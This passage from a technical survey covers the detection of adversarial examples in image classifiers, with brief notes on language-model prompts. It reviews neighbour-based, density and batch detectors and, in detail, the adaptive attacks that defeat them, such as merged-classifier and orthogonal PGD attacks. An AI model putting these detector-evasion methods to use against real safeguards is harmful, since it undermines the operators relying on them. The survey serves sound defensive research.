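*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines LID with a measure of curvature to find adversarial prompts to language models. *GradID* (2025) applies intrinsic dimension to a network's gradients instead of its activations and reverses the prediction. It argues that the loss is unusually sharp around adversarial examples, which constrains the gradients, so the gradients should have *lower* dimension than they do for natural inputs.

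*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Sarah Erfani and James Bailey, who also worked on the original LID detector, applies neighbour distances to models that combine images and text, such as CLIP. It computes four scores on these models' representations: LID, the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. Unlike LID, the average distance reflects how far away the data are. For each input, the reference set is a random batch of clean images.

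They expect this to work because the representations of such models are *anisotropic*, meaning that they vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest. They confirm this for several models by comparing them with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Under assumptions based on this structure, they prove that an attacked image is on average farther from a random clean image than its original was. They report consistently high AUROCs across models and attacks, including adaptive ones, without fine-tuning the model.

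The theorem is about an average, and an individual attack can deviate from it. It assumes that attacks have certain typical effects on representations, but Sabour and colleagues designed their attack to have a different effect, by placing the altered image's representation close to that of a natural image. The detector also needs attacked images to set its threshold or, in the case of LID, to train a regression, so the same question of transfer arises as with multiLID.

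### Training images that support the prediction

Neighbours in a representation are one way to find the training images relevant to a prediction. Influence functions are another. They estimate how the loss on an input $x$ would change if a training image $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A negative value means giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the loss on $x$, so $z$ is helpful. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, noticed that for clean images, the most helpful training images are usually close neighbours in the last hidden layer. For adversarial examples, the most helpful training images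 tend to lie far from the nearest neighbours.

Their detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training images for the network's prediction, and looks up each one's distance from the input and its rank among the input's neighbours. A logistic regression combines these numbers. The distance to the helpful images accounts for most of the detector's performance. That distance alone detected DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.998.

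The table gives AUROCs for attackers unaware of the detector, with the same attack used in training and testing. The AUROCs for deep k-nearest neighbours come from a regression that takes the method's p-values as inputs.

| Images and attack | Deep k-nearest neighbours | LID | Mahalanobis | Influence and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.868 | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.969 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
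| CIFAR-10, EAD | 0.852 | 0.835 | 0.894 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.785 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | 0.938 | 0.678 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100, EAD | 0.784 | 0.511 | 0.629 | 0.749 |

Its best result was an AUROC of 1.000 after rounding, against FGSM on SVHN. The gains were large on CIFAR-100, where LID and Mahalanobis distance did badly on several attacks. But the method is slow, since every new input requires an influence score for every training image. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues scored only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

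Cohen and colleagues also ran what they call a white-box attack, in which the attacker knew the method and the training data but not the detector's parameters. The attack added a term to the Carlini-Wagner objective that kept the altered image's representation close to those of the training images most helpful for the original image. On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that it was robust.

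This is a weak test because the added term works against the rest of the attack. The training images that support "truck" are mostly trucks, so the attack tries to make the network answer "car" while keeping the representation among the trucks. Moving the representation towards a training image of a car would make more sense. In the last layer, that should also produce the right neighbours and probably the right helpful images, but Cohen and colleagues didn't try it. They say they couldn't differentiate through the search for the altered image's own neighbours, the same obstacle that had stopped Ma and colleagues.

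### A graph of neighbours

Distances from the input to its neighbours leave out how the neighbours relate to each other. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, give a detector both kinds of information, and include known adversarial examples among the neighbours. They first store the last-layer representations of a set of clean reference images and of attacked versions of the same images. For a new input, they find its five nearest neighbours in this set and then the neighbours of those. Each image becomes a node in a graph, with the input at the centre and connected to every other node. The strength of the connection between two other nodes depends on the distance $d(i,j)$ between them:

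$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t\,d(i,j) + \theta}}$$

Training sets the constants $t$ and $\theta$, and a threshold then determines whether each value becomes a connection. A graph attention network, which learns how heavily to weight each connection, uses the whole graph to classify the input as adversarial or not.

When the detector had trained on the same attack it was tested against, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.999 for FGSM, 0.914 for PGD, 0.897 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.840 for AutoAttack. The best result was 1.000, on ImageNet and STL-10 (a set of photographs in ten classes), against an attacker unaware of the detector who used the boundary attack, which needs only the network's outputs. When Abusnaina and colleagues trained the detector only on Carlini-Wagner examples, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.631 for PGD and 0.585 for AutoAttack. The stored adversarial examples evidently help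 most when they resemble those the detector must catch.

Their "white-box" attacker knew the method, the training images and the reference set, but not the trained detector's parameters. The attack pushed the image's representation away from the adversarial examples in its graph, rebuilding the graph at each step. The detector's AUROC was 0.844 on CIFAR-10, 0.911 on STL-10 and 0.865 on ImageNet. On ImageNet it had been 0.861 against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, so the extra knowledge didn't help the attacker there. The test doesn't cover an attacker who has the trained graph network and could use its gradient directly, at least between changes of neighbours.

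Results for older methods also vary widely between these papers. Ma and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.989 for LID against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, while Cohen and colleagues reported 0.978, Lorenz and colleagues 0.912, and Abusnaina and colleagues 0.556. The networks differed, and Abusnaina and colleagues used the L-infinity version of the attack with only 50 steps. A new detector's lead over LID in one paper is therefore poor evidence of how large its lead would be in another.

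### Comparing an image's density with its neighbours'

An image's neighbours may be far away simply because its class is varied. The *local outlier factor* allows for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Markus Breunig and colleagues proposed it in 2000 for finding unusual records in databases. If $d_k(b)$ is the distance from a neighbour $b$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, and $N(a)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $a$, then

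$$\mathrm{lrd}(a) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N(a)} \max\{d_k(b),\, d(a,b)\}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N(a)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(b)}{\mathrm{lrd}(a)}$$

The first quantity, the local reachability density, is high when the neighbours are close. Taking the larger of the two distances keeps a single very close neighbour from dominating. The second, the local outlier factor, is near 1 for a point about as crowded as its neighbours. If an image has a density of 0.5 and its neighbours have densities of about 2, its factor is about 4, which marks it as an outlier. If its neighbours also had densities of about 0.5, its factor would be about 1, even though the image would be just as isolated.

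A detector from 2025 uses the reachability density on the ten activations that respond most strongly to an attack. It combines this density with two older scores, *whitening* and *feature squeezing*. Whitening is based on the principal component analysis that Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Feature squeezing checks whether the network's output changes when the image is blurred or reduced to fewer colours. The detector flags inputs whose three scores are jointly unusual under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to clean images.

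This detector was tested against an attacker with full knowledge, who added the detector's likelihood function to the Carlini-Wagner objective and had an L2 budget of 5. Its accuracy over clean and attacked images was 98.9% on MNIST, 74.5% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, and 54.4% on STL-10, where guessing gives 50%. LID's accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 tests was 45.3%.

The MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks. Mahalanobis distance and feature squeezing each scored about 99% alone on MNIST, which suggests that the attack usually failed. The evaluation also counted an attacked image as a success for the detector if the network still classified it correctly. In addition, the attack apparently had to work on a whole batch of images at once or leave them all unaltered. On CIFAR-10, neighbour density alone scored 51.6% against the informed attacker, while whitening alone scored 79.2%, more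 than the full combination, so the neighbours contributed little to any resistance the detector had on those images.

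## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Detectors based on dropout variance, kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, deep k-nearest neighbours and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) all became much less effective when researchers designed stronger attacks. Such attacks are possible against almost any detector that uses a network's representations, because an attacker can use gradients to change the detector's score as well as the label.

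### One more constraint on the search

Take a detector that flags an input when its score $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker needs a perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad s(x+\delta) \ge \tau$$

Worst-case detection requires that no $\delta$ meets all three conditions. If a detector flags every image that PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack produces, that is weak evidence that it meets this requirement. Those images are a tiny fraction of the misclassified inputs, and neither attack searches for the ones that the detector would accept.

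A linear sketch shows how much the extra condition might cost. Suppose that an L2 change of length 1 is just enough to change the label, and that the attacker may not raise the detector's suspicion at all. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the direction that changes the label fastest and the direction that raises suspicion fastest. If the attacker removes the suspicious part of the change and lengthens what is left, the total length becomes

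$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

This is 1.15 for $c = 0.5$, 1.67 for $c = 0.8$ and 3.2 for $c = 0.95$. The attack is impossible only at $c = 1$, where every change that moves the label also raises suspicion. In a space with thousands of pixel values, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a detector that measures something unrelated to the label barely increases the size of the change the attacker needs. Real networks are not linear, so the actual increase has to be measured.

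### The verdict on ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did significantly worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The least effective were second neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. One of these, by Gong and colleagues, caught 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner used the extra "adversarial" class that they also tried on dropout. With $Z_F$ for the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ for the detector's logit, which is positive for suspicious inputs, the merged classifier is

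$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

With class logits of 5, 2 and 1, a detector logit of 0.4 gives the extra class a value of 7, so it wins, while a detector logit of −0.4 gives it 3, so the first class wins. Any ordinary attack that makes $G$ choose a wrong class from the original list has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. This approach succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads a network's convolutional layers, had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but it caught 81% from the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a false positive rate of 28%. Designing the attack to evade this detector raised the distortion from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small for people to see.

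Another of the ten defences blurs each image by averaging over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. When the attacker didn't expect this, blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of low-confidence examples. But blurring is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through it. Blurring added no protection against attacks that did this.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody knew of any intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural images. This is a generalisation from ten failures on small images, and it leaves open that someone will find such a property. They also proposed rules for testing new detectors:

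- Use strong iterative attacks. FGSM and JSMA are fine as a first check, but most detectors that catch them fail against stronger attacks.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector fails too, by attacking a differentiable function that combines detector and classifier.
- Report true and false positive rates, ideally the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. An accuracy of 60% can be very useful if there are no false alarms, and useless if there are many.
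- Test on more than MNIST.
- Release the source code. For seven of the ten detectors, the code was unavailable even on request.

### Weak attacks and gradient masking

Following the second rule isn't enough if the attack is poor. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one that does, and the accuracy figure looks the same in both cases. A common cause of failed searches is *gradient masking*, where the network still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't point towards them. This happened in the failed attack on LID, where the nearest neighbours kept changing. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients.

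*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that deliberately masks gradients. In each layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient doesn't capture. The defence's inventors reported that a version with adversarial training classified 50.0% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image to find the overall slope of the loss, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. A network with adversarial training alone would have done much better.

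Results can be misleading even without masking. One ensemble of networks had a published accuracy of 48.4% under attack, but when Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three repetitions from different starting points. Switching to an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and works back towards the original reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

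Researchers can sometimes spot a weak evaluation without building a better attack. Accuracy should fall to zero when the attacker can change the image without limit, and an attack adapted to the detector should do better than one unaware of it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a direct test of whether an attack is strong enough. They modify the defended network slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support any claim about the original network.

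### Later tests of detectors

By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen, five of them with a detection step, and defeated all thirteen using already well-known techniques. They argue that such evaluations can't be automated, because each defence has to be tested with an attack designed for it.

One of the five, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image many times and flags it if the predicted class loses much of its lead. PGD examples tend to have an abnormally large lead, which noise reduces. Minimum-distance examples lie so close to the boundary that noise flips the label. The detector therefore catches both, but natural images lie in between, and an attacker can aim for that range. Tramèr and colleagues did so with a version of Sabour and colleagues' attack that matches the logits of a natural image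 $x_t$ from another class, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the images, far below its claimed detection rate of 71.4% at a budget of 8/255. When the attackers also averaged the objective over the random noise, the detector flagged none.

The idea also applies to speech. A detector by Yang and colleagues transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks the result against the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues optimised their attack against both transcripts at once and succeeded every time. The largest change to the sound wave rose only from a median of 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

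The detector that held up best used a separate adversarially trained network for each class. Its inventors tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes, although only the predicted class's score matters. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another, at a false positive rate of 5%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by at most another percentage point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. But even 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector.

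A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for a more general method. The usual attack minimises $\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda g(x')$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the wrong label and $g$ is the detector's suspicion. It often spends much of the perturbation budget on making an image look extremely innocent to the detector while the classifier still gives the right answer. Their *selective* attack therefore works on the classifier until the label is wrong, then on the detector, and switches back whenever the right label returns. The *orthogonal* version also removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal:

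$$\nabla\mathcal{L} - \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

This is the same correction as in the linear sketch, repeated at every step. They used it on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence trains deliberate weak spots into a network and flags inputs that exploit them. Dense layer analysis feeds hidden activations to a second network. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a copy that is given a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector checks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label and escaped detection, using the better of the two versions.

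| Detector | Original test, budget 0.01 | New attack, 0.01 | New attack, 0.031 | New attack, 0.031, half of clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The first three columns of results use a false positive rate of 5%. In the last column, the operator rejects half of all clean images and still misses most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the steganalysis detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier, so the result for that detector is less direct than the others.

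According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed models that handle both images and text.

### Tramèr's reduction

Detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He counts a detector as robust on an image if it accepts the clean image with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels each input within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon/2$, for at least as large a share of images.

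The classifier works like this on an input $\hat{x}$:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return that label. (If there is none, guess.)

To see why this works, suppose an altered image $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean image $x$. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is within range and is accepted. The input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an input or labels it correctly, so the accepted input has the right label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

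Nobody can carry out the search in step 2 exactly for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. The classifier needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, currently limits robust classification. For example, adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. A claim of robust detection at $\varepsilon$ therefore deserves as much doubt as a claim of robust classification at $\varepsilon/2$.

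He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than the best one known. The table shows four. He calculated the implied accuracy, which is a lower bound, by subtracting the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%.

| Detector | Images and norm | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy | Best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
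|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

These figures are calculated as if a detector's results on a few fixed attacks held for all attacks. Many of the papers never established that, and some may not have been meant to claim it. The noise test, in the last row, passes the check comfortably, yet the logit-matching attack reduced its detection rate to zero. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector works, although failing it is a reason for suspicion.

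The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, and human eyesight suggests that robust classification is possible. A robust detector might also be practical even when the classifier built from it needs an impractical search. Doubling the perturbation size that a defence can handle is also a real gain. Tramèr proved a converse, in which a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. This detector also rejects clean images near a decision boundary. Certified methods come close to this factor of two in practice, with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a classifier and 37% at 8/255 for a detector.

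The proof also requires distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, at least when their size is measured by the number of adjoining pixels. It concerns only the existence of inputs that evade detection and doesn't establish whether a particular attacker can find them.

### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Density detectors could still work against an attacker who knows them if every adversarial example lay off the manifold of natural images. Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly, two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on millions of random test points. But a gradient search restricted to the sphere found misclassified points close to correctly classified ones. All points on a sphere are equally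 typical of the data, so even a detector that used the true density could not flag the misclassified ones.

The geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains how errors can be rare yet close to many points, though nobody has shown that photographs have this geometry. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one point in ten million of a unit sphere in 500 dimensions. However those errors are arranged, at least half of all points on the sphere lie within about 0.23 of one, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

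David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele studied more realistic images in 2019, including handwritten characters, clothing and faces. They approximated each manifold with a generative model, then attacked the classifier by changing the generative model's internal code for an image instead of the image's pixels. This produced adversarial examples on the learned manifold, while ordinary pixel attacks mostly produced examples off it. The off-manifold hypothesis therefore seems to describe standard attacks fairly well, but not all adversarial examples, which helps explain why density detectors catch the standard ones. Stutz and colleagues regard the on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and if they are right, the remedy for those is a more accurate classifier.

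### Testing a whole batch

A detector that sees many inputs together can look for a shift in their distribution, even if no single input stands out. The early version of this idea, based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), failed on raw pixels when Carlini and Wagner re-ran it. MMD measures how similar images are within and between two samples, using a similarity function $k$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x') + k(y,y') - 2k(x,y)\big]$$

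Here $x$ and $x'$ are clean reference images, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the incoming batch. To set a threshold, the operator pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the score for each split. The incoming batch triggers an alarm if it scores higher than 95% of the random splits, so at most about 5% of clean batches trigger a false alarm.

Later versions compare representations instead of pixels and do better, but they need large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *USAD* that MMD on representations detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They attribute this to MMD being most sensitive to a shift in the average, whereas attacks mainly change the spread.

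Their method, published in June 2026, replaces MMD with two other measures. *Variance discrepancy* compares how spread out the representations are in the two samples. With a Gaussian similarity function, the spread is one minus the average similarity between different images. *Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* adds random noise to each image, records how its representation varies, and compares these patterns between the samples. USAD combines the two measures, giving less weight to whatever they have in common.

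Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of PGD, which raised the classification loss while lowering whichever measure the defender used. The table shows the share of adversarial batches detected for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255.

| Measure | PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 39% | 91% |
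| USAD (both) | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The results for USAD are impressive for such small batches. But the adaptive attack combines the goals of getting the wrong label and a low score in one objective, which Bryniarski and colleagues found inefficient. It may also need to target the two measures separately. The large drop for variance discrepancy shows that an attacker can suppress at least one of them. An attack that alternated between the classifier and the two measures would be a stronger test.

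An attacker can also hide adversarial inputs among other people's inputs. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches that were 60% clean, but only 35% of those that were 80% clean. One adversarial image among 49 clean ones would presumably go undetected. An alarm doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial, and a harmless change in the data, such as a new camera, could also trigger an alarm. Batch tests are therefore better suited to detecting a sustained attack than to protecting any single decision.

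### Two detectors from 2026 and the attackers they guard against

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) return to Mahalanobis distance in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, using it to detect adversarial examples, machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks. They estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class from the most tightly clustered part of the reference data, so that a few bad samples can't distort it. They prove that the estimate tolerates a large share of corrupted data.

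This guarantee covers an attacker who contaminates the defender's reference data. An attacker who alters an input at test time faces a fixed mean and covariance matrix, and the distance is as easy to differentiate as before. The obvious test for such a detector is Borji's adaptive attack, which only had to add the Mahalanobis distance to its loss. The final step is a classifier trained on the distances of clean and attacked samples, and it may not transfer to new attacks.

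In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to try to keep the attacker from knowing the whole detector. Their detector multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, then rounds it down or up to a neighbouring prime number, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector finds the image's neighbours in an ordinary network's representation and again among the rounded images, and a classifier checks for mismatches between the two sets.

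A secret key is a legitimate defence, since cryptography also assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key. Kaul and colleagues report strong results against adaptive adversaries, but how much such results mean depends on how the attacker dealt with the key. Someone who doesn't have it can draw many random keys $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and follow the average gradient,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{r_i}(x)$$

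much as the attack on dropout worked on many random networks at once. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker would replace it with a smooth approximation, such as leaving the pixel unchanged.

That approximation could be very good here. One of the paper's examples scales pixels to the range 0 to 10,000, where neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart. The key then changes a pixel by at most 0.0036 of the full range, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so it hides little. The design may have a second weakness. Kaul and colleagues say that clean images of every class have neighbours with nearly random labels among the rounded images. If an attacker gave an image of a truck the representation of a natural car, as Sabour and colleagues' attack does, its two neighbourhoods would look much like those of an ordinary car. The paper proves that adversarial inputs create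 a mismatch, but the proof relies on an assumption about how attacks move representations, and this attack would be a good test of it.

### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are a problem even when no attacker tries to evade the detector, because attacks are rare. With one attack per thousand inputs, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5% raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones for every 100,000 inputs, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $p$ of inputs is adversarial,

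$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 95% of attacks at the stricter thresholds, which is optimistic. Few published results are for false positive rates below 1%. Some detectors can't be set that low without more data. With 750 calibration images, for instance, the conformal guarantee behind deep k-nearest neighbours doesn't cover false positive rates below 1/751, or about 0.13%. Batch tests raise fewer false alarms, since 100,000 clean inputs make only 2,000 batches of 50, and a 5% false alarm rate gives about 100 alarms.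 But at one attack per thousand inputs, few of those batches would contain more than one adversarial image.

### What detectors are still good for

Some attackers may run a standard attack from a public library without adapting it to a detector, and several detectors catch most such attacks. This protection is fragile, since raising the attack's confidence setting alone was enough to get past LID.

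A detector can also make attacks harder by forcing larger changes to the image or by slowing the search. On MNIST, dropout forced changes large enough to be nearly visible. The steganalysis detector could process only one image per second, so Bryniarski and colleagues ran only one of their two attacks on it.

Keeping the classifier's weights from the attacker helps the defender more than adding a detector does. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner could fool a network whose weights they knew with an average L2 distortion of 2.05. When they had to build the examples on a substitute network trained on different data, they needed a distortion of 5.1 to succeed 98% of the time. Adding a detector that gives adversarial examples a class of their own raised this only to 5.3.

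An attacker without the weights may also have to try several times on the live system, and each attempt may trigger an alarm. If a detector catches each attempt with 95% probability, independently of the others, an attacker who can retry freely has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. If the operator blocks the account at the first alarm, the attacker's chance is 5%. This rule works only if the false positive rate is very low. At a false positive rate of 5%, an honest user who sent 14 ordinary images would also have a better than even chance of being blocked.

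## Training and certifying confidence that holds under perturbation

A detector doesn't change the network, so an attacker who can produce confident wrong answers only has to get them past one more test. Researchers can instead change the network so that small changes to an image have little effect on the network's answer or confidence. Reverse cross-entropy changes only how a network represents clean images, while adversarial training trains it on attacked ones. UCAT, a remedy for CLIP, also uses adversarial training.

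### Adversarial training and overconfidence

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on natural images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, lowers the average of the *largest* loss within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

At each training step, the program uses PGD to perturb a batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their true labels. With ten PGD steps per image, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

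Cross-entropy loss is very large for a confident mistake, so a network that can't get every attacked image right should learn to be less confident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing 71 adversarially trained networks, each with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident in both right and wrong answers. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the adversarially trained networks' confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

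On clean images, though, confidence picked out mistakes about equally well in adversarially trained and ordinary networks. The same was true on images from the Square attack, which makes random changes to an image and needs only the network's outputs. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to the gradient attacks used in training. The ordinary networks may have done well on the Square images for a simpler reason. The attack stopped here when the label flipped, which leaves the image near the decision boundary, where any network's confidence is low. None of the attacks tried to raise confidence in the wrong answer.

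Lower confidence doesn't guarantee better calibration either. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images was 0.047 with ordinary training and 0.077 with adversarial training. Their figures imply that adversarial training lowered average confidence from 97.7% to 94.6%. But accuracy fell further, from 93.0% to 87.0%, so the network was more overconfident overall.

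Adversarial training can also make a network underconfident. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a calibration error of 0.207 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, against 0.031 for an ordinary one. An attack that raised the adversarially trained network's confidence without changing its predicted labels reduced the error to 0.119, so its confidence must have been too low before the attack.

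### The price in accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 184 of the 186 listed networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The table gives the leading entry on each of the four rankings as of July 2026, and the average loss in clean accuracy across the compared networks.

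| Images and budget | Leader, clean | Leader, under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no one had published a figure for the same design. If we count only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the other losses change little. The best ordinary networks of any design reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

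All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations of its features around their averages. The leaderboard's newest entry also dates from 2024. The best listed network still misclassifies a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, even though the perturbations are too small for most people to notice, so an operator needs some way to tell which predictions are wrong.

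### Teaching confidence to fall

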